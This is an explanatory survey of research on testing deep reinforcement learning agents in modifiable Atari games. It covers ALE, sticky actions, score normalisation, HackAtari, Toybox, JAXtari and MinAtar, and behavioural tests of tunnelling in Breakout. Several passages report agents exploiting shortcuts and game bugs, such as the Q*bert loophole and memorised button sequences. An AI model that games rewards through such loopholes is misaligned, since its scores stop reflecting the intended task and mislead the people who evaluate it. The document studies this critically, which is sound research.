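# Testing and explaining the behaviour of deep reinforcement learning agents in controllable games

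## Game-playing agents and what their scores leave unknown

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the program's actions. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, have been a standard testing ground for more than a decade, and the best programs now outscore a reference human player on every game in the usual set of 57. These scores measure how well a program plays the game it trained on. The rule the program follows stays hidden because the network stores it as a mass of numbers. To find the rule, researchers rebuild or patch the games so they can move the ball, remove an enemy or shift a wall, then watch how the trained program reacts.

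### How an agent learns to play

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball off it to knock bricks out of a wall near the top. The player loses a life by missing the ball. The program that plays the game is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (move left, move right, launch the ball or do nothing). The game then returns a new picture and a reward, which is the number of points just scored. An episode is one run, from the first ball to the loss of the last life.

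The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) note in *TOYBOX* that a policy may involve chance: if the picture shows the ball falling to the left of the paddle, the policy might give "left" a probability of 90% and divide the rest among the other moves. The picture is generated from the game state, the variables that determine that moment of play. In Breakout, these include the position and speed of the ball, the position of the paddle and the list of bricks still standing.

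Points often arrive long after the action that earned them, because the ball needs time to travel from the paddle to the wall. Many algorithms therefore learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. For an action a in a state s it has the form

q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ the reward at the step after it, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the setting in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a brick that falls at the next step counts in full and one that falls 50 steps later counts for about 0.61. An agent with good estimates can simply take the action with the highest value.

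Four training algorithms recur in the experiments on Atari agents:

- DQN (deep Q-network), which the company DeepMind published in 2015, trains a network to estimate the value of every action and mostly picks the highest.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy and a value estimate together, and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does much the same but limits how far one update can shift the policy.
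- IMPALA runs many copies of the game at once and sends their experience to a central learner, which corrects for the delay between play and learning.

DQN made Atari games well known in reinforcement learning. After each action, the algorithm compares the network's estimate of that action's value with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action, then adjusts the network to shrink the gap. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN used the same network design and settings on 49 games, learning only from the pixels, the available actions and the score. It beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them.

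### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a research platform from 2013 that runs the original game programs in an emulator, software that imitates the old console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for choosing these games: they vary widely, people find them challenging, and outside developers wrote them, so experimenters could not bias them towards a favoured method.

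An agent usually doesn't see the game as a person does. In the common set-up, the agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. The software shrinks each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four, because a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Most set-ups also clip the rewards, so that any gain becomes +1 and any loss −1, which lets the same settings work across games with very different scoring. Clipping slightly changes the goal. In Breakout, for example, a brick from the top rows is worth seven points and one from the bottom rows is worth one, but the learning algorithm receives +1 for either.

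A more serious problem was that, in almost all the games, the emulator gave the same outcome for the same actions from the same start. A program can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores every history it has tried and follows the best one found so far. On Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, more than twice DQN's 673.

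Their remedy was sticky actions. At every step, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. The resulting delays soon put any fixed sequence of button presses out of step with the game. When the team repeated its experiments with sticky actions, the Brute's average on Space Invaders fell to 148, while DQN averaged 687. On Asterix, the Brute dropped from 6,909 points to 308, and DQN only from 3,501 to 3,123. DQN's scores on the five games in this comparison evidently did not depend on a memorised sequence. Sticky actions do not test which features of the screen DQN responded to.

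### The human-normalised score

Points in Breakout and points in Pong have no common scale. Researchers therefore rescale each game so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1, or 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN. DQN's human-normalised score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 13.27, or 1,327%.

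That number is high partly because the human score is low. A full wall in Breakout is worth 432 points, and the reference player averaged less than a tenth of that. Small changes in the human score also have a large effect on the result. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses a human score of 30.5 for Breakout, which would raise the same DQN result to 1,387%. Averages over many games can also mislead, since a few huge values can dominate them. DQN's mean over 49 games was 241%, but its median was 93.5%, and it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and hard to reach.

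### In what sense Atari is solved

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented a single algorithm that beat the human reference on all 57 games in the usual set. It trained a family of 32 policies, ranging from strongly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a selector that learned which one to run in each episode. Earlier agents had higher average scores but failed completely on some games. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a mean human-normalised score of 5,662% against Agent57's 4,766%, but beat the human reference on only 51 games.

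Agent57 passed the reference on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but it took 78 billion to pass it on the last one, Skiing. That is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. Later work needed far less play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that on the maze game Amidar, Agent57 scored 330 points after a billion frames, whereas its successor MEME scored 7,363 after 200 million. Badia and colleagues trained and tested without sticky actions, and they reported each agent's best average during training, a convention that favours the agent. They also wrote that the result did not mark the end of Atari research.

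The human reference score has drawn more criticism than the agents. It comes from one professional games tester at DeepMind who, according to *Human Learning in Atari* by Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, practised each game for two hours before the scored episodes. Tsividis and colleagues recruited online participants who had never played the game assigned to them. In three of the four games, participants reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The comparison favours the participants somewhat, because it uses each participant's best score so far but the tester's average. Even so, the results give little reason to think that the tester's scores are the upper limit of human play.

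Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed measuring agents against world records. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400%, while the median for Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, is roughly 200%. With the records set at 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two of 58 games. When the researchers retrained it with sticky actions and the other conventions that Machado and colleagues recommend, its median fell to 2.6% and it beat the record in only one game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argues that agents should be compared with records and that claims of superhuman play are premature. Records are a harsh standard, though, because each is a dedicated player's best single performance, often over several hours, while an agent's score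 is an average over episodes that usually stop after 30 minutes.

"Solved" therefore means only that one algorithm, trained afresh on each game, can exceed one tester's average on all of them. Researchers still test algorithms on Atari games. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, tested a new algorithm on 57 of them, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports human-normalised scores on ten especially hard ones. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes ALE as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning and as "far from being solved", because some agents with excellent scores fail when someone makes a trivial change to the game.

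### Why equal scores can hide different policies

A made-up game shows how this can happen. A ball falls down one of three columns, a lamp lights up above one of them, and the agent must move its paddle under the ball. In the training game, the lamp always lights up above the ball's column. One policy moves the paddle to the ball, while another moves it to the lamp.

| Ball | Lamp | Occurs in training | Policy that follows the ball | Policy that follows the lamp |
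|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | catches | catches |
| middle | middle | yes | catches | catches |
| right | right | yes | catches | catches |
| left | right | no | catches | misses |
| middle | left | no | catches | misses |

The ball and lamp can appear in nine combinations, and training includes three of them. In those three, the ball-following and lamp-following policies make the same moves and so earn the same score. Across all nine, the ball-following policy catches the ball every time, while the lamp-following policy catches it three times. Each of the six unseen combinations allows three moves, so 3⁶ = 729 different policies catch every ball in training.

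More testing in the training game cannot distinguish the two policies. A score depends only on what the agent does in the states that come up, and two policies that behave the same in all of those states produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, however many episodes the researcher runs. Sticky actions do not help either, because the lamp still shines above the ball even if they make the paddle late.

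Real games leave far more room for such disagreement. Breakout's wall has 108 bricks, each present or absent, so there are about 3 × 10³² possible patterns, though ordinary play could never produce many of them. A standard training run of 200 million frames covers only a tiny fraction of these patterns. Two agents can also act differently in states they saw during training and still earn the same score.

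Foley and colleagues accept that an agent may overfit its training game if it is only meant to score well there. They ask for further tests when a researcher makes claims about the agent's reasoning or how it would perform in other settings.

### What a controllable game makes it possible to ask

The lamp is an example of a shortcut, a cue or rule that earns reward in the training game but stops working when an inessential feature changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a possible shortcut in Pong. The game's program moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent could infer the ball's height from that paddle. They add that training and evaluating an agent in the same game hides any such shortcut.

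To expose it, a researcher needs an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the game state, the rules, the pixels or the agent's network, made to see how behaviour changes. Researchers can use interventions to answer counterfactual questions, such as what the agent would have done at this moment if the lamp had been on the right and everything else had stayed the same. A behavioural test puts the agent in such a constructed situation and checks a prediction about what it will do.

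ALE is poorly suited to such tests. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out in *TOYBOX* that very little inside its games can be systematically altered, because the source code is not public. A controllable game removes this obstacle by letting a researcher read and change its state or rules, then continue running it from there. Researchers have made such games by rewriting the originals, as in Toybox and JAXtari, or by overwriting the emulator's memory while a game runs, as in HackAtari. They can use these games to investigate three kinds of question about a trained agent.

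- **Does the agent use this feature?** The researcher changes one thing, such as the score on the display, and leaves the rest alone. If the agent's choices shift, its policy depends on that feature in that situation. If they do not, the feature may still matter in other situations.
- **What would the agent do if this changed?** The researcher launches the ball at an angle that never occurred in training, for instance, and records whether the paddle still meets it.
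- **Is a proposed explanation right?** Kumaran and Hassabis wrote that DQN learned to dig a tunnel through Breakout's wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. If an agent does aim for tunnels, it should quickly finish one that lacks a single brick, wherever on the wall the researcher places it.

The last kind of question needs the most thought, because several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Foley and colleagues note that a Breakout agent that seems to aim at bricks may instead have memorised a sequence of actions, or learned only to keep the ball in play. A useful test puts the agent in a situation where these explanations predict different moves. A drop in score after the game is changed is weaker evidence on its own, because the new version may simply be harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore look for changes that do not make people play worse.

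## Rebuilding and patching Atari games so that they can be changed

Researchers have gained control of Atari games in three ways. HackAtari leaves the original program running in the emulator and overwrites numbers in its memory. Toybox and JAXtari are rewrites of whole games in new code, intended to match the originals closely. MinAtar is a set of five miniature games that keep only the main rules of the originals. Overwriting memory preserves the original game but can change only what the program stores there. A faithful rewrite opens every rule to change, but it takes much more work and leaves some doubt about whether the new game is the same. A miniature needs little compute but lacks parts of the original that a researcher may want to study.

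### Overwriting the emulator's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. A running game uses these bytes to store quantities that change, such as the player's position and the speed of each car. ALE gives researchers all 128 numbers but doesn't label them. In 2018, Foley and colleagues thought their Breakout tests couldn't be run in ALE unless someone spent a lot of time working out what each byte did.

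In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out which bytes of a game's memory hold the positions of its objects, for 44 games. They first wrote a program that finds objects in the picture by their colour and likely position. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but only the paddle appears inside the playing field. They then had people, random programs and DQN agents play the games while this program tracked the objects, and looked for bytes whose values changed with an object's position. They also changed individual bytes and watched what happened on the screen.

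Even after the right byte is found, its value often needs interpreting. In Kangaroo, several bytes together determine the player's position, and they give the height as a category rather than a coordinate. OCAtari therefore includes rules for each game that convert the raw numbers into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and colour. An object-centric agent can receive this list instead of pixels.

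The team checked the lists against those from the picture-based program. The average F1 score across seven games was 94%, where 100% would mean that both lists contained the same objects. Two neural networks built to discover objects in pictures scored 77% and 31% on the same games. Some of the disagreement arises because objects can be in memory without appearing in the picture, such as a blinking ghost in Ms. Pac-Man during the frames in which the console does not draw it. Reading memory was about 50 times faster than searching the picture.

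*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses the same map of memory to change the games. One of its examples is Freeway, in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. Bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing 0 into each turns every car black. Bytes 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars travel side by side.

A byte that tracks an object does not always control it. In Pong, bytes 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Writing to byte 21 moves the paddle, but writing to byte 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. Both bytes match the paddle equally well during normal play, so the only way to tell them apart is to change each one and see whether the paddle moves.

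HackAtari can apply a change at every step, such as keeping an enemy switched off, or once at the start of an episode, such as selecting a different maze. It can also replace the reward. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. Overwriting a few bytes adds almost no running time, so training on a variation is about as fast as on the original game.

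Kangaroo shows the limits of editing a game's memory. In this game, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. HackAtari can switch off the monkeys because their data are in memory. It cannot move the ladders because, as Delfosse and colleagues explain in *JAXtari*, their positions are fixed in the game and do not appear in its memory. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent looks for a ladder or simply walks to a familiar spot needs a version with the ladder somewhere else. Memory edits, which mostly remove or freeze parts of a game, cannot provide that version.

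### Toybox: three games with an editable state

Toybox contains a paddle game (Breakout), a maze game (Amidar) and a shooting game (Space Invaders), chosen for variety. The games are written in Rust and controlled from Python, and Toybox is designed to let researchers change them without knowing Rust or recompiling anything. Each game is also a drop-in replacement for its ALE counterpart in OpenAI Gym, the standard Python interface between games and training programs, so that existing training code can run on it.

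Tosch and colleagues divide each game's data into two parts. *Config* holds what normally stays fixed from the start of an episode, such as the board layout and the rules for enemy movement. *State* holds what may change from one frame to the next, such as the ball's position and the remaining bricks. A researcher can pause a game at any frame, export its state as text, edit it and resume play from the edited version.

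One of their scripts tests an Amidar agent against enemies that hunt the player. In condensed form, it looks like this:

```
config = toybox.get_config_json()    # export the settings
config['enemies'] = []               # remove every enemy
for start in starts:                 # add five hunters
    config['enemies'].append(hunter(start))
toybox.write_config_json(config)     # load the edited settings
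obs = env.reset()                    # begin a new episode
while not finished:
    action = agent.step(obs)         # the trained agent chooses
    obs, reward, death, info = env.step(action)
    log_step(toybox)                 # record what happened
```

The first line copies the settings into an ordinary Python structure. The script then empties the list of enemies and adds five new ones. `hunter(start)` stands for a short entry giving an enemy's type, starting place and direction. An enemy of this type wanders at random until the player is in its line of sight, then moves towards the player. The script loads the new settings and runs 30 trials, each lasting until the trained agent dies or runs out of time. The agent's network stays the same, so any change in its play comes from the new enemies or from chance, which the repeated trials help to average out. Each of the team's experiments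 took fewer than 200 lines of code, not counting the code needed to load the agent.

Toybox is also faster than the emulator. Tosch and colleagues measured both on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz processor, averaging 30 trials of 10,000 steps. The table gives speeds in thousands of frames per second.

| Game | ALE, direct | Toybox, direct | ALE, through Gym | Toybox, through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
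| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Toybox's Breakout runs more than four times as fast as ALE's when both are run directly. But most researchers would use the Gym interface, which slows both versions by roughly 95% and reduces Toybox's advantage to about two to one. Through Gym, a single copy of Breakout would take about 8 hours to produce 200 million frames in Toybox and 16 hours in ALE, not counting time for learning.

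### How closely Toybox matches the originals

The developers of Toybox had no source code to copy and no formal description of the games. Even the manuals were unreliable. Atari's manual for Breakout, for example, mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. Much of an Atari game's behaviour also depends on the console's hardware and on tables of stored values. Foley and colleagues therefore thought it nearly impossible to reproduce the games bug for bug, and aimed for versions that people could not tell apart from the originals.

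Tosch and colleagues later looked for a better measure of how closely Toybox matches ALE, because people might overlook a difference that matters to a neural network, or notice one that doesn't. They compared the scores of trained agents in the two versions. For each game, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms, A2C, PPO and ACKTR (a relative of A2C with a more elaborate way of updating the network). They trained the agents for 50 million steps, changing only the training seed between agents that used the same algorithm, and evaluated every agent over 30 games. Scores were similar in ALE and Toybox, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order.

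One exception was an ACKTR agent that failed almost completely at Breakout, averaging below two points in every trial. Toybox has only the first level of Space Invaders, while ALE continues to later levels that differ considerably, so the researchers did not treat those scores as comparable. This leaves only Breakout and Amidar to test fidelity. The researchers judged the match in these two games from plotted rankings and set no threshold for how large a difference would count as a failure. In the Toybox code repository, the developers acknowledge that both versions have idiosyncrasies and invite corrections.

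### JAXtari: many games on a graphics processor

JAXtari applies the same idea to at least 45 games, written in JAX, a Python library for numerical programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Agents usually train on a GPU, but the Atari emulator runs on the central processor, so data must constantly move between the two. JAXtari avoids this by running the games on the GPU too, thousands of copies at a time.

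Each game in JAXtari is a function that takes the current game state and an action, and returns the next state, the observation and the reward. The state is an ordinary data object, so a researcher can change it between any two steps. JAXtari can give an agent either the screen image or a list of the objects on screen. The list leaves out hidden variables, such as the counter that decides when an enemy reappears.

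JAXtari has two systems for changing a game. An internal modification alters the rules or graphics before JAX compiles the game, so the change runs at full speed. A post-step modification edits the next state after the game has computed it as usual.

Delfosse and colleagues demonstrate internal and post-step modifications by removing the monkeys from Kangaroo. The internal version replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does not change them. The post-step version runs the original function, then switches the monkeys off after every step. Because the level layout is in the editable code, other modifications can centre the ladders, mirror their positions or add a fourth. Another replaces the coconuts with larger fireballs.

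Kangaroo has about two dozen ready-made modifications, but at least 18 games, including Amidar, have none yet. Anyone who wanted to repeat the Amidar test in JAXtari would have to write the new enemies first.

JAXtari's main practical advantage is speed. It reached at least a million steps per second on a benchmark of 15 games, while the two fastest versions of the emulator tested, ALE-VectorEnv and EnvPool, peaked at 360,000 and 280,000. JAXtari ran on one A100 GPU, and the emulators ran on two server processors with 128 cores in total. Despite this difference in hardware, the comparison is still relevant to the many laboratories that already train their agents on GPUs and have to choose between these options.

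PPO agents trained on pixels completed 100 million training steps in 32 minutes on average, and in under an hour in each of the 15 games. Agents given lists of objects took about eight minutes on average. A researcher can therefore train several agents with different seeds, test them on many changed games and revise the experiment on the same day.

To check their rewritten games, the team combined language models with human testers. The procedure had four stages:

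1. A language-model agent read ALE's documentation and the original manuals and wrote a list of each game's actions, rules and scoring.
2. A second agent matched every item on the list to lines of code. It also flagged any code that no item explained.
3. People reviewed the matched code. Where the second agent had flagged something unexplained, they played the original game alongside the new one to see whether the behaviour was genuine.
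4. The team trained PPO agents on both versions and compared their learning curves, which plot score against training time.

In Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and can press a button to reverse a floe's direction, which removes one block from the igloo. The second agent found code that let the player reverse floes without losing a block once the igloo was complete, a rule missing from the list. Human testers confirmed that the original game has the same rule. Without that test, someone might have changed the code to match the manual and made the game less faithful to the original.

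### MinAtar: smaller games on a grid

A researcher who does not need the full game can use a reduced one. *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) provides simplified versions of Breakout, Seaquest, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders on grids of 10 by 10 squares. The agent receives a stack of grids, one for each type of object, instead of a picture. In Breakout, separate grids mark the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the ball's previous position, which lets the agent tell which way the ball is moving.

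The smaller games are also simpler. MinAtar's Breakout has three rows of bricks, and the ball travels only along diagonals. Every game ends the first time the player dies, and the agent chooses among six actions instead of up to 18. Sticky actions repeat the previous move with probability 0.1 instead of 0.25, because one move covers more of the board. Space Invaders has no mystery ship and no shields, because shields that crumble under fire are hard to represent on such a small grid.

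These savings let Young and Tian train 30 agents with different seeds for every combination of algorithm and game. They write that Atari studies rarely use more than five seeds. Each DQN agent trained for 5 million frames. On Seaquest, each frame took about 8 milliseconds on a single processor, so the whole run took about 11 hours. The game accounted for only 0.03 milliseconds of each frame, and the agent accounted for the rest.

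Researchers have mainly used MinAtar to compare algorithms. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) uses it to measure how much several extensions to DQN contribute. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) uses it for ablations, experiments that remove one component of an algorithm at a time, because running them on ALE would take too much computation. It also cites earlier work in which ablations on MinAtar reproduced the results of those on ALE.

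That is good evidence that MinAtar can substitute for ALE for comparing how well algorithms learn. It is much weaker evidence about the rules that agents learn. Young and Tian did see Breakout agents clear a path up one side of the wall and trap the ball above it, much as agents do in the full game. But MinAtar can't show whether a Space Invaders agent takes cover behind shields, because its version of the game has no shields.

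### Does a finding in a rebuilt game hold for the original?

The main objection to rewritten games is that an agent might behave differently in the original. How serious this is depends on what the researcher claims. Suppose a researcher trains a PPO agent to a high score in Toybox's Breakout and shows that it ignores a nearly finished tunnel. This refutes the claim that any agent with a high score at such a game must have learned to aim for tunnels. To draw conclusions about what DeepMind's DQN agent learned from the original Breakout in 2015, however, the researcher needs some reason to think that training in the two versions produces similar policies.

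Matching learning curves provide only part of that reason. They show that points are about equally easy to find in both games and that the algorithm gets about as far in each. A large mismatch would suggest a mistake in the rules or the scoring. But agents with equal scores can follow different policies, as with the ball and the lamp. A rewrite could make one cue slightly easier to learn than another and barely change the curve.

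*JAXtari* also uses a loose standard for a match. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with three seeds per game and report that final scores in the two versions were of the same order of magnitude, which would allow one version to yield several times as many points as the other. Their observation that agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of some games, including Kangaroo and Bank Heist, is more telling because it compares what the agents do, not just how much they score.

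A stricter check is to train an agent in one version and run it in the other. Delfosse and colleagues do not expect their agents to pass, because they write that small differences in implementation or in the random numbers are enough to stop a policy from transferring between independently written simulators. Researchers therefore have to train new agents in JAXtari instead of loading existing ALE agents for testing. The right baseline for a changed game is also the unchanged game in the same simulator. If an ALE agent's score fell in a modified JAXtari game, the cause could be the modification or the change of simulator.

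A policy can transfer between a game and its rewrite when the two are close enough. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, used a coding agent to translate existing games and simulators into faster code. They tested each component separately, then the components together, and then whole episodes with the same random numbers and actions in both versions. Last, they ran policies trained in each version in the other. In their Pong, agents trained in the original scored 28.04 there and 28.01 in the translation, and agents trained in the translation scored 28.23 there and 28.22 in the original.

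The researchers counted two versions of Pong as equivalent if a statistical test placed the difference within one point, and the Pong results easily meet this standard. Their evidence is weaker for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 in that version and 1,133 in the reference version. The researchers list the two versions as equivalent, although the gap of 107 exceeds the margin of 100 they had set.

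Karten and colleagues' success with Pong does not carry over directly to Atari. The Pong they translated was a modern 225-line program whose source code they could read, while the developers of Toybox and JAXtari had to recreate games without the source code. Karten and colleagues point out that a transfer test covers only the situations a trained policy reaches, so a stronger policy might expose differences that a weaker one never meets. Behavioural tests deliberately put agents in situations that ordinary play seldom or never produces, and two versions that agree throughout ordinary play could still differ in those situations.

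### The Q*bert bug

A rewrite can also leave out things that nobody knew were in the original. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes the colour of each one. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, let each play one episode, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

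One of the resulting agents finished the first level of Q*bert and then began jumping between platforms, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to almost a million points before the episode reached its time limit. The researchers did not know why. But the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation runs.

A developer who rewrote Q*bert from its manual would have no reason to include this bug, and JAXtari's checks could easily miss the omission. The first language-model agent lists documented rules, and the second looks for code that those rules do not explain, so they have nothing to compare when a bug appears in neither the manual nor the new code. Human testers would notice the omission only if they happened to trigger the bug in the original, and a learning curve would reveal it only if the agents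 being compared found the exploit.

Losing such a bug does no harm for many questions. The blinking platforms in Q*bert, for example, have no bearing on whether a Breakout agent aims for tunnels. But researchers need the original program to study how agents use loopholes that the game's designers never intended, or why an agent reached a particular score in ALE. HackAtari keeps the original program, although overwriting a byte can put it into a state that its programmers never planned for.

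The two methods have different weaknesses, so a result found with both is more convincing than a result found with only one. Blüml and colleagues found with HackAtari that agents often score worse on easier versions of a game, and Delfosse and colleagues saw the same pattern in agents trained and tested in JAXtari. Overwriting memory in HackAtari can have side effects, and the rewritten games in JAXtari can contain errors, but neither problem can explain the drop in both.

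## Breakout and Space Invaders: do agents aim for tunnels and use shields?

The best-known claim about what an Atari agent has learned concerns Breakout, where DQN dug a tunnel at one end of the wall. Kumaran and Hassabis counted this among its "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". A widely shared video, quoted by Marcus (2018) in *Deep Learning*, went further, claiming that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel is "the most effective technique to beat the game".

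Researchers agree that DQN opened tunnels in Breakout but disagree about why. The agent may look for places where a tunnel is nearly open and aim the ball at them, or it may just keep hitting the ball to the same part of the wall until a hole forms. Watching the agent play the normal game cannot settle the question, because both policies produce tunnels.

### Evidence from watching and from heat maps

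A tunnel is valuable because a ball trapped between the ceiling and the wall hits one brick after another, with no risk that the paddle will miss it. Discounting adds to the advantage. Suppose 20 bricks fall, each worth a clipped reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Their total discounted value is about 12.3 if one falls every five steps, but only about 2.0 if one falls every 40 steps. Training therefore favours any policy that gets the ball behind the wall early, whether or not that policy responds to tunnels.

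In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied how DQN tunnels through the wall in Breakout. They recorded 120,000 game states from a trained agent, along with the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and mapped the states so that those with similar activity were close together. The agent carved a tunnel on the left side of the wall, then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. Once it started carving, it stayed in the same group of states on the map until the tunnel was open. Its value estimate rose as it removed bricks from the tunnel, and peaked when the ball could get through. The map also showed that the agent struggled when few bricks remained, as the ball often followed a fixed path that hit none of them.

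In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained an agent with A3C, a variant of A2C in which many copies of the agent play at once and update a shared network independently. They blurred small patches of the screen and measured how much the network's output changed. This produced a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the output. From videos of these maps, they concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. In their example, the value estimate hardly depended on the wall at first. Twenty frames later it was sensitive to the far left of the wall, and it stayed that way for the next 70 frames.

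But this sensitivity was in the agent's value estimate. The team compared agents from different stages of training and found that the value estimate came to depend on the upper left corner, while the choice of action came to depend on the ball and paddle. If the policy always sends the ball to the left corner, a thin patch of wall there means that the agent is close to scoring many points quickly, and a good estimate of future reward has to take this into account even if the policy ignores the bricks.

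Other researchers drew opposite conclusions from similar pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tracked heat maps over six training runs. The network first focused on controlling the ball, and late in training on the corners of the playing field, where the agent dug its tunnels. They took this as a clear sign of strategic behaviour. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, trained PPO agents whose networks produce heat maps as they play. In one type of network, the hot spot moved to the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, which they took as a sign that the agent favoured shooting through it. In another type, the hot spot settled on the upper part of the screen after the agent had destroyed several bricks there, and stayed there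 when the ball moved away. They suggested that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

A researcher has to change the wall to choose between these readings. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) did this to test the heat maps, and found that when a tunnel moved sideways, the hot spot on it did not move with it. Toybox made it possible to test the agent's play in the same way.

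### Three requirements for a Breakout agent

Foley and colleagues borrowed a method from software engineering, acceptance testing, in which a program must meet a list of stated requirements before anyone puts it to use. They wrote three for Breakout:

- The agent can quickly clear a single remaining brick, wherever it is.
- The agent can return the ball whatever the angle of its launch.
- The agent quickly finishes a nearly complete tunnel, wherever it is.

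They trained two agents in Toybox using PPO with its default settings, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. The first averaged 407 points (standard deviation 86) and the second averaged 777 (standard deviation 154). A player wins Breakout by clearing two identical walls worth 432 points each, so on average the first agent fell just short of clearing one wall, while the second scored enough to clear one wall and four-fifths of the next. The second agent plays very well by the usual standard. Zahavy and colleagues had noted two years earlier that the best agents stopped at about 450 points.

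In every test, the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. It failed if it lost the ball or ran out of time. The researchers ran 30 trials of each situation. The wall has 108 bricks, so the single-brick test alone took 3,240 trials per agent.

### The last brick

In the first test, the researchers removed every brick but one and counted the steps until the agent hit it. They repeated this for every brick in the wall. Players typically see a board like this near the end of a level, and a player who can aim should clear it quickly.

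The median time to clear a last brick ranged from 20 steps for the easiest bricks to 400 for the hardest. The agent with more training cleared many more bricks quickly, but its hardest bricks took as long as the other agent's hardest. Neither map of clearing times had an obvious pattern, although Foley and colleagues had expected symmetry across the wall. They concluded that the agents were not particularly good at aiming at a last brick.

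They suspected that longer training had improved the agents' aim in some places more than others, and wanted to check whether the fast bricks had often been left until last in training. If the agent had instead learned only to keep the ball in play, it would clear the last brick whenever the ball happened to hit it. That would also explain the loops that Zahavy and colleagues saw in DQN, where an agent kept the ball in play without clearing the last few bricks.

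### Unfamiliar launch angles

For the second requirement, the researchers varied the ball's initial direction around the full circle in steps of 5 degrees, giving 72 launch angles, only a few of which had appeared in training. They then let the agent play out one life and recorded its score.

The agents did better than the researchers had expected. For every launch angle except horizontal, the agent with 50 million steps of training cleared the whole wall in at least one of its 30 trials. Its scores varied widely, so it did not necessarily clear the wall in most trials. Horizontal launches don't test the agent, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever, out of reach of both the paddle and the bricks.

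When the ball was launched vertically, the same agent sometimes kept it in the exact centre of the board, hitting it repeatedly with the exact centre of the paddle and making no progress. A ball moving straight up and down can reach only the bricks directly above it, and has nothing left to hit once they are gone. A human player would soon hit the ball off-centre to change its direction. The agent met the researchers' requirement as worded, because it returned the ball every time. But one would expect this behaviour from a policy that has learned to keep the ball in play and collects points in normal games because the ball is always moving sideways too.

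### A tunnel that lacks one brick

The third test addressed the tunnel claim directly. The researchers picked a brick and removed the others in its column, so that only this brick blocked the way to the ceiling. They left the other columns full and timed how long the agent took to remove the brick. They repeated the test for every brick in the wall.

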